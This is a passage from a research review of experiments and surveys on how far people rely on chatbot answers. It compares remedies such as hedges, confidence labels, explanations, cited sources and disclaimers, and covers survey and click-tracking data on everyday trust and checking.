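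In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people with it declined 6 percent. The live AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded AI answers. This time, people without AI declined 44 percent, and people with it declined 3 percent.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries do in a search engine.

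| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, with money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| The same, with money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

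When no money was at stake, people in these three experiments got 27 percent of the questions right without the AI and 9 percent with it. Many people must therefore have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

These figures come from different experiments, though they are often quoted together, as in Constantin (2026), *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The share of declined answers fell from 44 to 3 percent in one experiment, the largest drop of the five, and from 17 to 1 percent in the experiment that measured confidence. Constantin also writes that incentives "barely helped". They had only a small effect on how often people declined, but they doubled the share of right answers when advice appeared automatically. When people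 could choose whether to see the advice, they asked for it less often if money was at stake.

Even with money at stake and reminders of the payment rule before every question, people who could ask for AI help declined to answer 8 percent of the questions, got 16 percent right and got 76 percent wrong. Under that rule, they lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

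Declining less often isn't a mistake in itself. If p is a person's chance of being right, then answering is worth, in cents,

10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is positive whenever p is above 0.5, so anyone who thinks the AI is right more often than not should answer. In the versions without money, a wrong answer carried no penalty. These participants' mistake was misjudging the AI's accuracy. Their average confidence of 76 would have been about right for a chatbot that answers three-quarters of such questions correctly. People without AI were well calibrated on average: their confidence was 30, and 28 percent of their answers were right.

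People who didn't have money at stake seem to have copied most of what the AI told them. The researchers used 18 recorded answers, three for each question. One said that the turtle was green, which they counted as correct. Another said that a football team played in white with dark blue trim, and the accepted answer was "white". Someone who copied every answer would have scored between 6 and 11 percent, which is about what these participants scored.

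Because nearly all the advice in these experiments was wrong, they can't show whether people would have told good advice from bad. Mixing the two lets researchers measure that ability separately from people's general readiness to agree. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists one such experiment, a difficult quiz in which false answers from a chatbot appeared among correct ones.

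### What artificial error rates can show

The obvious objection to all these experiments is that real chatbots are not wrong this often. Testers found a chatbot error rate of 14 percent on questions about voting logistics. At that rate, if errors are independent, only about 1 user in 2,600 would get four wrong answers in a row (0.14⁴), as every student with the unhelpful adviser did. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried their film questions on newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered most of them correctly, but all three were wrong about the car in an Italian comedy.

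Because of this objection, these results can't be used to estimate how much harm chatbots do. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the chatbot was wrong as often as it was right. If it had been right 86 percent of the time and participants had otherwise behaved the same way, they would have gained about 217 right answers and lost about 20 over 1,000 questions.

It is less clear how the error rate affects how people respond to a false answer. High error rates may have made participants more suspicious than ordinary users, at least when they got feedback. If people miss rare errors in text as they miss rare targets in pictures, they could accept a larger share of wrong answers in everyday use than in these experiments, even though there would be far fewer wrong answers in total.

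Other features of the designs probably exaggerate reliance. The researchers chose questions on which people's own judgment was poor, and little or nothing depended on the answers. Jones and colleagues offered no reward for accuracy, and the largest payment for a correct answer in the other experiments was 20 cents and a lottery ticket. People were more careful when they had something to lose, as they would be if they weighed the effort of checking against the loss from an error, but nobody tested a loss as serious as an uncounted ballot. Jones and colleagues also told participants not to look anything up, while Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether theirs did. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often people would check an answer elsewhere.

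The advisers that Jones and colleagues used were also less likely than an ordinary chatbot to change their answers, because their instructions forbade it. A chatbot that makes a mistake without being told to may correct itself when a user challenges it. GPT-4.5 sometimes changed its answer despite its instructions. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5 (the right answer is day 9), it abandoned this position in 54 percent of conversations. GPT-5 never changed its answer in the fourth experiment, which left that question out.

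The objection doesn't affect the finding that trust starts high. In their first conversation, people had seen none of the chatbot's errors, and most of those who disagreed with it switched to its answer. Later success increased their reliance only modestly. In the fourth experiment, the fairest comparison Jones and colleagues could make showed reliance rising from 74 percent in the first conversation to 90 percent after four correct answers, and they found this rise only in an analysis they hadn't planned.

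There is also good evidence that feedback reduces reliance on a bad adviser. Jones and colleagues found this with students and with older adults online, and the results from Shaw and Nave's paid participants are consistent with it. How much feedback would reduce reliance in ordinary use is less clear. If a chatbot is wrong 14 percent of the time, 55 percent of users would see no errors in their first four answers, so even perfect feedback would at first reassure most users.

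The artificial error rates strengthen the result without feedback more than any other. Jones and colleagues compared an adviser that was always right with one that was always wrong, and even this difference had no detectable effect on whom people believed in the last conversation. People are therefore unlikely to notice the much smaller difference between a chatbot that is right 85 percent of the time and one that is right 95 percent. Users who know something about a subject may do better, because a more accurate chatbot will tend to agree with them more often, whereas the experiment made both advisers agree with participants equally often. The direct evidence also comes only from students at one American university, over five short conversations, since the experiment with older adults gave everyone feedback.

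Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, most of them will be better off for answering. The remaining few will give a false answer instead of admitting that they don't know, and anyone who relies on them will lose a useful warning.

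## Experiments on confidence labels, sources, warnings and checking tools

To reduce the number of people who believe a chatbot's false answers, developers can have it hedge, show how confident it is, link to its sources, display a warning or make readers wait. Any of these might reduce overreliance just by making people doubt everything the chatbot writes, but it is more useful if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

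The table uses invented numbers to show the difference. A chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Its users either get no help, become more doubtful in general, or get a clue that separates right answers from wrong ones.

| | No remedy | General doubt | Useful clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
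| Gap between the two shares | 20 points | 20 points | 50 points |
| Mistakes | 22 | 34 | 16 |

Both remedies reduce overreliance. But people with general doubt make 12 more mistakes than before, because they reject 16 more right answers in order to avoid 4 wrong ones. The gap in the third row is a rough measure of discrimination. (A change in caution alone can move it a little.)

If the chatbot were right only half the time, general doubt would do no harm, because people would make 40 mistakes in 100 answers with or without it. This matters because the AI was wrong on half the questions in most of the experiments below. Suppose a remedy lowers the share of wrong answers people accept by x and the share of right answers they accept by y. If the AI's accuracy is a, the remedy reduces mistakes only when

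(1 − a) × x > a × y, which means a < x / (x + y)

For general doubt, x and y are both 0.2, so it helps only if the AI is right less than half the time.

### Hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on hedging. In 2023 the researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Most participants also saw answers from an invented AI search engine. These were adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong. For one group, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right.

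People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI 75 percent of the time and answered 73 percent of questions correctly, compared with 81 percent and 64 percent for people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People without any AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet, did about as well as the group with first-person hedges, answering 74 percent correctly, and took about half a minute less per question.

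Random hedges made people more accurate, probably by sending some of them to look elsewhere. In the group with first-person hedges, people reported searching the internet for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the others. They accepted 48 percent of wrong answers with a hedge and 56 percent of those without one. For right answers, the figures were 89 and 92 percent. By the formula above, hedges like these would reduce mistakes only if the AI was right less than about 74 percent of the time.

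### Confidence scores

A chatbot could do better by hedging only when it is likely to be wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 conference paper, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how people respond to accurate and misleading confidence labels. They had 184 people try 20 hard logic puzzles alone and then see a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on 10 puzzles. The label was accurate on 8 puzzles, meaning that a right answer had high confidence or a wrong one had low confidence. It was misleading on 7 and medium on the other 5.

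After seeing the AI's suggestions, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with fitting confidence labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they accepted the AI's answer more often than not if it was labeled high confidence, but mostly rejected it if it was labeled low confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues describe this as a comparison of well-calibrated and miscalibrated scores, but every participant saw both kinds of label in one session. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would use a consistently well-calibrated system, or how much the labels added, since nobody saw the suggestions without them. Calibration is also a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. If a well-calibrated system gives 90 percent confidence to a set of answers, one in ten of them should be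 wrong, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those as miscalibrated.

The result shows why a confidence score is useful only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and labels 72 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones "high confidence". A reader who checks only the other 18 answers will check half of the errors. If the labels were random, those 18 answers would include only three or four errors on average. People who followed the labels as closely as Fregosi's participants did would then reject good answers and accept bad ones for no reason.

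Current chatbots probably fall somewhere between these cases. Steyvers and colleagues found the internal confidence of some older models fairly informative, but Marchal and colleagues considered newer ones still too confident. Another difficulty is technical, because the probability a model gives to its words isn't the probability that the claim is true. A model may split the probability between "large" and "big", which lowers the figure for each word without making the claim less likely to be true. It may also give a high probability to one wording of a false claim.

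Readers may also misunderstand an accurate score. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about possible displays such as "85% confidence". Some thought the number meant the chance the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

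### Explanations

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people find errors, as the highlighted routes did in the maze experiments. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of explanation chatbots write. They gave 308 people difficult general-knowledge questions, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young (they don't, because echidnas also lay eggs). An AI called Theta answered half the questions wrongly. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

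| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 points | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | +5 points | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | +3 points | 82 seconds |

The gap is negative in the first row because the researchers picked questions that people usually get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report that the difference was not significant.

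*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, from May 2026, compares several types of explanation. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged an AI's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers, half of them right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

People who saw only the answer accepted 60 percent of the right answers and 54 percent of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 74 percent of the right answers and 58 percent of the wrong ones. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, people accepted 68 percent of the right answers and 47 percent of the wrong ones. People who saw the model's full working accepted 75 percent of the right answers and 54 percent of the wrong ones, and those who saw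 a summary of it accepted 66 and 51 percent.

The paper concludes that one-sided explanations and the model's working are persuasive but not informative, and that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its own figures are more favorable to the alternatives. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw the full working accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and those who saw the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls "false trust", was highest with no explanation (47 percent, compared with 41 to 44 percent for the others).

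The groups were also too small to rank the explanations reliably. With about 100 wrong answers per group, two groups would typically differ by about 7 points by chance. People who saw the two-sided explanation rejected wrong answers more often than people who saw no explanation, but only by about that much. Arguing both sides is a promising idea, but this result is weak evidence that it helps.

People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When they said the model's full working had helped them understand how it reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time, but only 56 percent of their judgments were correct.

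### Sources

In the experiment with Theta, people who got sources without an explanation accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who got neither. Chatbots nearly always give explanations, so the effect of adding sources to an explanation is more relevant. Adding them raised acceptance of right answers by about 2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about 6, but people took 18 seconds longer per question.

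Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one on every question that offered them. When people opened a source, they spent about a minute longer on the question. If Theta was wrong, they still gave the right answer only 37 percent of the time, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When they left the sources closed, they gave the right answer 24 percent of the time. Participants chose whether to look, so opening the sources may not explain the whole difference.

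People may also overstate how much they read. In the 2023 medical experiment, the groups with AI said they had relied on reading the linked pages for 64 to 72 percent of their answers, but they had opened a link for only 31 to 35 percent. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the pages. One participant wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

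A link can also make an answer seem more credible even when the linked page doesn't support it. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation by Liu and colleagues, who found that popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made statements that their sources didn't support. Unlike ordinary users, participants in the experiment couldn't have been misled by an invented or irrelevant link. But 29 of them said they had rejected answers because they came without sources, a habit that would make a chatbot with bad sources more convincing than one with none.

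Some of Theta's wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves, so people could notice a problem without a link. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted 70 percent of these answers, compared with 83 percent of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three wrong answers had contradictory explanations, and the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so something else about those questions may explain the difference.

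A more detailed display might spare readers the work of opening pages. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each one with evidence from the papers. It also marks unsupported claims and points out what the answer omitted. In a study with 26 researchers, people trusted the AI less with this tool than with ordinary citations, but they didn't edit its text any more than they did with the citations. They were short of time, and some found the display cluttered. Editing is an imperfect measure of reliance, because a good passage should be left alone. But the tool has helped people little if they doubt a text more and still don't change it.

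### Labels and icons on the screen

Warren and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 5,151 American AI users in June 2025. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong and came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, another indicator or no indicator. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100.

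On average, people rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person's rating of a right answer would be higher than another person's rating of a wrong one about 55 percent of the time, little better than chance. The indicators barely changed these ratings, and no two of the six versions differed significantly.

People rated answers marked as high confidence slightly higher than those marked as low confidence (3.77 versus 3.62). The labels were unrelated to whether the answers were right, but they changed ratings about as much as correctness did. High-confidence labels raised ratings of both right and wrong answers. After Warren and colleagues told people whether the answer was right, trust no longer differed between the types of indicator. On average, trust fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator.

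This is good evidence that a small label has little effect on first impressions, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone would act on the answer. People also saw only screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so it tested only the effect of seeing the icons.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making readers more careful. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice written by GPT-4o.

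One group saw advice followed by a sentence telling them to verify it and adapt it to their problem. Another saw uncertain words highlighted in pink or red, with red marking words to which the model had given a probability below about 37 percent. A third group got an implicit answer, which argued for an option without naming it or left out the last step of the calculation for the jars. The rest saw ordinary advice.

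The table covers the law school questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. Bad advice includes a suggestion to switch from one wrong answer to another.

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

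Highlighting came closest to making people doubt advice in general, because it increased their rejection of good advice nearly as much as their rejection of bad advice. It also lowered their ratings of the advice's accuracy and helpfulness. The highlights were based on how predictable each word was, so they may often have marked unusual words rather than doubtful claims.

Bo and colleagues measure success by dividing the share of good advice that people accept by the share of bad advice they accept. General doubt can raise this ratio even if the gap between the two shares stays the same. In the invented example at the start of this section, the ratio rises from 1.29 (90/70) to 1.4 (70/50). The disclaimer did well on both measures and was the only remedy that significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). But the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and the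 disclaimer didn't significantly improve people's final answers.

With the jars, no remedy improved the ratio, and the implicit answer seems to have made things worse. People who got it moved more than halfway towards good and bad advice equally often, 45 percent of the time. Many probably didn't bother to finish the calculation. The implicit answer also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice, relative to their first answer, while the disclaimer added little time.

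Warnings are easy to add, but the evidence that they work is mixed. In Liao and Sundar's health experiment, a small warning icon didn't reduce trust. Bo's participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and the researchers warn that people who see it under every answer may learn to ignore it.

### Help that depends on the user's trust

A remedy for overreliance can harm people who already trust the AI too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore tried matching the help to the user's level of trust. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors chose diagnoses based on lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI that was right 64 or 71 percent of the time. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

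These ratings predicted what the doctors did next. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

The assistant then adapted to the ratings. If trust fell below 5, it gave reasons for its answer, and people had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. If trust rose above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason judged the results by adding overreliance and underreliance. This is a good test of discrimination, because the sum is 100 percent minus the gap and doesn't fall if people merely swap one kind of mistake for the other.

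When trust was low and the person had disagreed with the AI, the supporting reasons cut this total by 9 to 38 percent and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10 to 19 percent. When trust was high, the counterarguments cut the total by 19 to 36 percent and improved accuracy by 8 to 20 percent. Giving the same explanations on every problem was less effective, and always giving supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate.

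In a separate experiment on the science questions, making people with high trust wait 10 seconds before deciding also reduced their mistakes. Some of the benefit of explanations may therefore come from slowing people down. But a message that the AI was "thinking", shown for 10 seconds when trust was low, made no clear difference.

These are among the most encouraging results for any remedy, though each group had only 20 or 30 people. They would be hard to reproduce in an ordinary chatbot, because participants got feedback after every answer and kept telling the assistant how much they trusted it. Other experiments have found that feedback alone is a strong remedy. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead of asking them, but their estimates weren't accurate enough.

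### Which remedies helped people tell right from wrong

The table applies the formula from the start of this section to the experiments that report the necessary figures. The middle columns show changes in percentage points.

| Remedy | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Extra time | Fewer mistakes if the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random first-person hedge | Medical | −3 | −8 | About 11 seconds (not significant) | Less than 74% of the time |
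| Sources added to an explanation | General knowledge | +2 | −6 | 18 seconds | At any accuracy |
| Two-sided instead of one-sided explanation | Science and maths exam | −6 | −11 | Not reported | Less than 64% of the time |
| Disclaimer | Law school test | +5 | −12 | Little | At any accuracy |
| Highlighted words | Law school test | −14 | −18 | Some | Less than 56% of the time |
| Implicit answer | Law school test | −8 | −19 | More | Less than 70% of the time |

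The limits in the last column are rough, because the changes they are based on are uncertain and people may behave differently with a more accurate AI. They also give equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much harm, the limit for the random hedge would rise from 74 to 97 percent.

Among the remedies an ordinary chatbot could use, showing sources has the strongest evidence. The disclaimer seemed to work better, but that result comes from only two questions and did not carry over to the jar task. Adaptive explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones on science questions and diagnoses, but they needed feedback and trust ratings to work. If readers understood confidence labels, the labels could help to the extent that the model's own confidence is reliable.

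Even showing sources helps only modestly. Suppose a chatbot is right 86 percent of the time and people respond to its sources as they did to Theta's. Over 1,000 questions, they would make about 23 fewer mistakes but spend about five more hours, or about 13 minutes for each mistake avoided. That extra time is worthwhile for questions about medicine or a ballot, but not for trivia.

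## Surveys and records of everyday use

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the questions, and often the chatbot's mistakes as well. In everyday use, people choose what to ask and whether to check the answer. Researchers can study these choices by surveying people or by recording what they do on their computers, and the two methods produce rather different results.

### Use, trust and claimed checking

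About half of American adults now use chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, a report for the polling organisation Pew. They asked whether people "ever use" a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 49 percent said yes, compared with 33 percent in 2024. The earlier question was whether people had "ever used" one, which could include anyone who had tried a chatbot once, so the real increase may be larger. When Pew Research Center (2026) repeated the new question in June, the figure was 51 percent.

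In the February survey, 42 percent of adults said they used chatbots to search for information and 20 percent to get medical advice. Sixty percent said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10 percent weren't sure whether they did. Twenty-eight percent of adults said chatbots made them better informed, and 5 percent said less informed. Because only about half of adults use chatbots, that 28 percent amounts to 57 percent of users, though people can also feel better informed by false answers if they don't discover the errors.

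Pew asked about health in more detail in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). Thirty-four percent used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The most common reason was getting information quickly (28 percent of all adults), followed by working out what was causing symptoms (25 percent). Fifteen percent used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor.

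The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, has run two large surveys in several countries. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The share who had used generative AI in the past week rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of a yearly survey that reached almost 100,000 people in 48 markets in 2026, found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year.

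How much people seem to trust chatbots depends heavily on the question and on who answers it. The accuracy ratings in the table come from 5,111 Americans surveyed in October 2025 for Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*

| What people said | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They trust news from AI chatbots | Everyone, many countries | 20% |
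| They trust news from AI chatbots | Chatbot users, many countries | 44% |
| They trust ChatGPT | Everyone, six countries | 29% |
| They trust AI answers in search results | People who had seen one that week, six countries | 50% |
| Health information from chatbots is highly accurate | Americans who get it | 18% |
| Health information from chatbots is highly convenient | Americans who get it | 48% |
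| Health information from chatbots is extremely or very helpful | Americans who use chatbots for health | 47% |

Most of these figures are well below those for older sources. Among Americans who get health information from doctors and other health care providers, 65 percent call it highly accurate, and 37 percent of people in the news survey trust most news most of the time. Each trust figure comes from a single point in time, so the figures show that trust is fairly low but not whether it has changed as use has grown.

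### Why people use what they say they don't trust

Part of the puzzle disappears once one asks whose trust is low. In the news survey, 44 percent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. If a tenth of people are users, then

average trust = 0.1 × 44 + 0.9 × 17 ≈ 20 percent

So the low average mostly reflects the views of people who don't use chatbots. If use doubled and the new users trusted chatbots as much as current users do, the average would rise only to about 22 percent.

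The health figures show the same pattern. Among people who often get health information from chatbots, 45 percent call it highly accurate, compared with 13 percent of those who get it sometimes or rarely. The overall figure is 18 percent, which implies that frequent users make up only about a sixth of the total.

Trust may lead people to use chatbots more, and distrust keeps some people away. Most non-users in the February survey gave possible inaccuracy as a reason, though lack of interest was a more common major reason (Pew Research Center, 2026). But use may increase trust, since frequent users see many apparently good answers and seldom discover the bad ones. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

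Convenience explains much of the rest. Users of chatbots for health were far more likely to call the information convenient than accurate, and 22 percent of all adults said they used chatbots because the information cost little or nothing. Choosing convenience can be sensible. Someone wondering at midnight whether a rash can wait until Monday may prefer a fairly accurate answer now to a very accurate one in three days. In the six-country survey, people who trusted AI search answers often praised their speed, and one respondent called them "usually close to what I'm looking for". The Reuters Institute's researchers compare this to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best.

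Some survey questions measure attitudes to AI in general rather than trust in its answers. A 2025 study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries found that over half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. But people may dislike AI for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its answers. In the Pew survey, 71 percent expected it to make their personal information less secure. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66 percent) and also the most likely to think AI would be bad for society (48 percent).

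### Trust after hallucinations

People may also trust a chatbot on some matters and not on others. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) looked for this pattern in people's own descriptions in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. In the winter of 2024–25, 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, filled in an online questionnaire, mostly about ChatGPT. The 187 who used language models were asked 4 multiple-choice questions and 11 open ones.

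About two-thirds of the users said they had come across hallucinations. Forty-nine percent of users said this had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a small loss of trust and 31 percent a large one. One person had gone back to ordinary Googling, while another had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. Several said their trust depended on what they needed. One trusted the information completely if it was "ok to be wrong", but only 70 to 80 percent if it had to be correct. Another would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions in unfamiliar fields, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases.

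Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the context and don't cause general distrust. These descriptions fit the idea that people check more when an error would have worse consequences. A chatbot doesn't become less accurate because a question is important, so the person whose trust fell from 100 to 70 or 80 percent was probably describing how willing they were to rely on an answer, not how likely it was to be right. The study didn't compare participants' trust with the accuracy of the answers they received, so it can't show that their trust was well calibrated.

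The conclusion also fits some participants better than others. Only 11 percent said they consciously adapted their trust to the situation, while 31 percent had lost a lot of their trust. At least two of the people in the larger group seem to have lost it while filling in the questionnaire, which included an example of a hallucination. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." Participants could also describe only the hallucinations they had noticed. Most of those who had noticed any said they recognized them by their poor content, but an expired ballot deadline wouldn't stand out in that way.

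The study also shows how much claims about checking depend on the wording. Thirty-eight percent of users said they always verified a chatbot's information, 51 percent did so selectively and 11 percent never did. A report could therefore say that 89 percent check at least sometimes or that 62 percent leave at least some answers unchecked. Ryser and colleagues cite as background the 47-country study, in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. That is close to the 62 percent in their own study, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

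A few participants said they always verified what ChatGPT wrote, but also admitted to relying uncritically on its summaries. They may not have thought of a summary as information that needed checking. People may also remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't, or give the answer that sounds responsible. Researchers therefore need records of what people do.

### How often people open the sources

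Researchers have both asked people about the links under AI summaries and recorded clicks on them, so reported use can be compared with actual use. In the six-country survey, 33 percent of those who had seen an AI search answer in the past week said they always or often clicked its links, 37 percent said they sometimes did, and 28 percent said they rarely or never did.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches. About 18 percent of these produced an AI-generated summary, which Google calls an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to these pages, compared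 with 15 percent when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

The Reuters Institute's survey figures are hard to reconcile with web-tracking data, although its researchers describe the two as broadly in line. If everyone sees equally many summaries, and the third who say they always or often click do all of the clicking, an overall rate of 1 percent would mean that they open a source in about 3 percent of the summaries they see (0.01/0.33 = 0.03). Even if they were also counting clicks on ordinary results, which would bring the overall rate to 9 percent, they would be clicking only about 27 percent of the time.

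Some of the gap comes from differences in method. The survey covered six countries, while the tracking covered only one. Chapekis and colleagues looked only at the next page a person visited and at no more than three sources per summary, so they missed anyone who opened a fourth source or came back to one later. They also collected the search pages in April, when some summaries may have differed from those people saw in March. Still, people probably overstate how often they check sources. In the 2023 experiment on medical questions, participants said they had relied on linked pages for about twice as many answers as they had opened links for.

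People who trusted AI search answers were more likely to say they clicked the source links (46 percent) than people who distrusted them (20 percent). If people clicked mainly to catch errors, one would expect the reverse. The Reuters Institute suggests that people click to learn more, or that they come to trust the answers after seeing that the sources match. People who distrust the answers may also skip both the answers and their links.

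People who use standalone chatbots for news may click for different reasons. Across 27 markets, 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source. Only 9 percent used chatbots for news at all, so about 40 or 50 percent of those users said they clicked through this often. Those who clicked were more likely than users of search engines and social media to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about the source. Nobody tracked their clicks, so the share who click may be inflated too.

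A low click rate isn't necessarily a sign of bad judgment, since many searches are about things that hardly matter. But it does limit how many errors people can catch this way:

share of wrong summaries whose sources people open ≤ click rate / error rate

If 10 percent of summaries were wrong and people opened a cited source for 1 percent of all summaries, they checked at most a tenth of the wrong ones this way. If only 1 percent were wrong, they could in principle have checked all of the wrong ones. This limit applies only to cited sources, and people can find an error just as well through an ordinary search result or a second search.

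Summaries also seem to make people visit other sites less. The browsing records alone couldn't establish this, because an easy question may both produce a summary and need no further reading. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query and for people's individual habits, and the difference remained, but such adjustments can't account for everything. An experiment that Agarwal (2026) presented at an economics seminar gives better evidence. As the researchers explain in ProMarket, they recruited over 1,000 people in early 2026 and followed them for two weeks. A browser extension removed the summaries for a randomly chosen group. When a summary appeared, it reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8 percent and increased searches without any click by 34.5 percent. People didn't search any more or less often.

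AI summaries replace some visits to other websites. Some of those visits might have led a reader to notice a mistake, while others would only have confirmed a correct answer. Click data can't show how many were of each kind.

### Behaviour during a chat

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in records of people's conversations with a chatbot. They recruited 77 people from two universities to use a chatbot based on GPT-4 for three kinds of task: a quiz, a summary of an article and a travel plan. Part of the quiz involved ranking items by their importance for survival.

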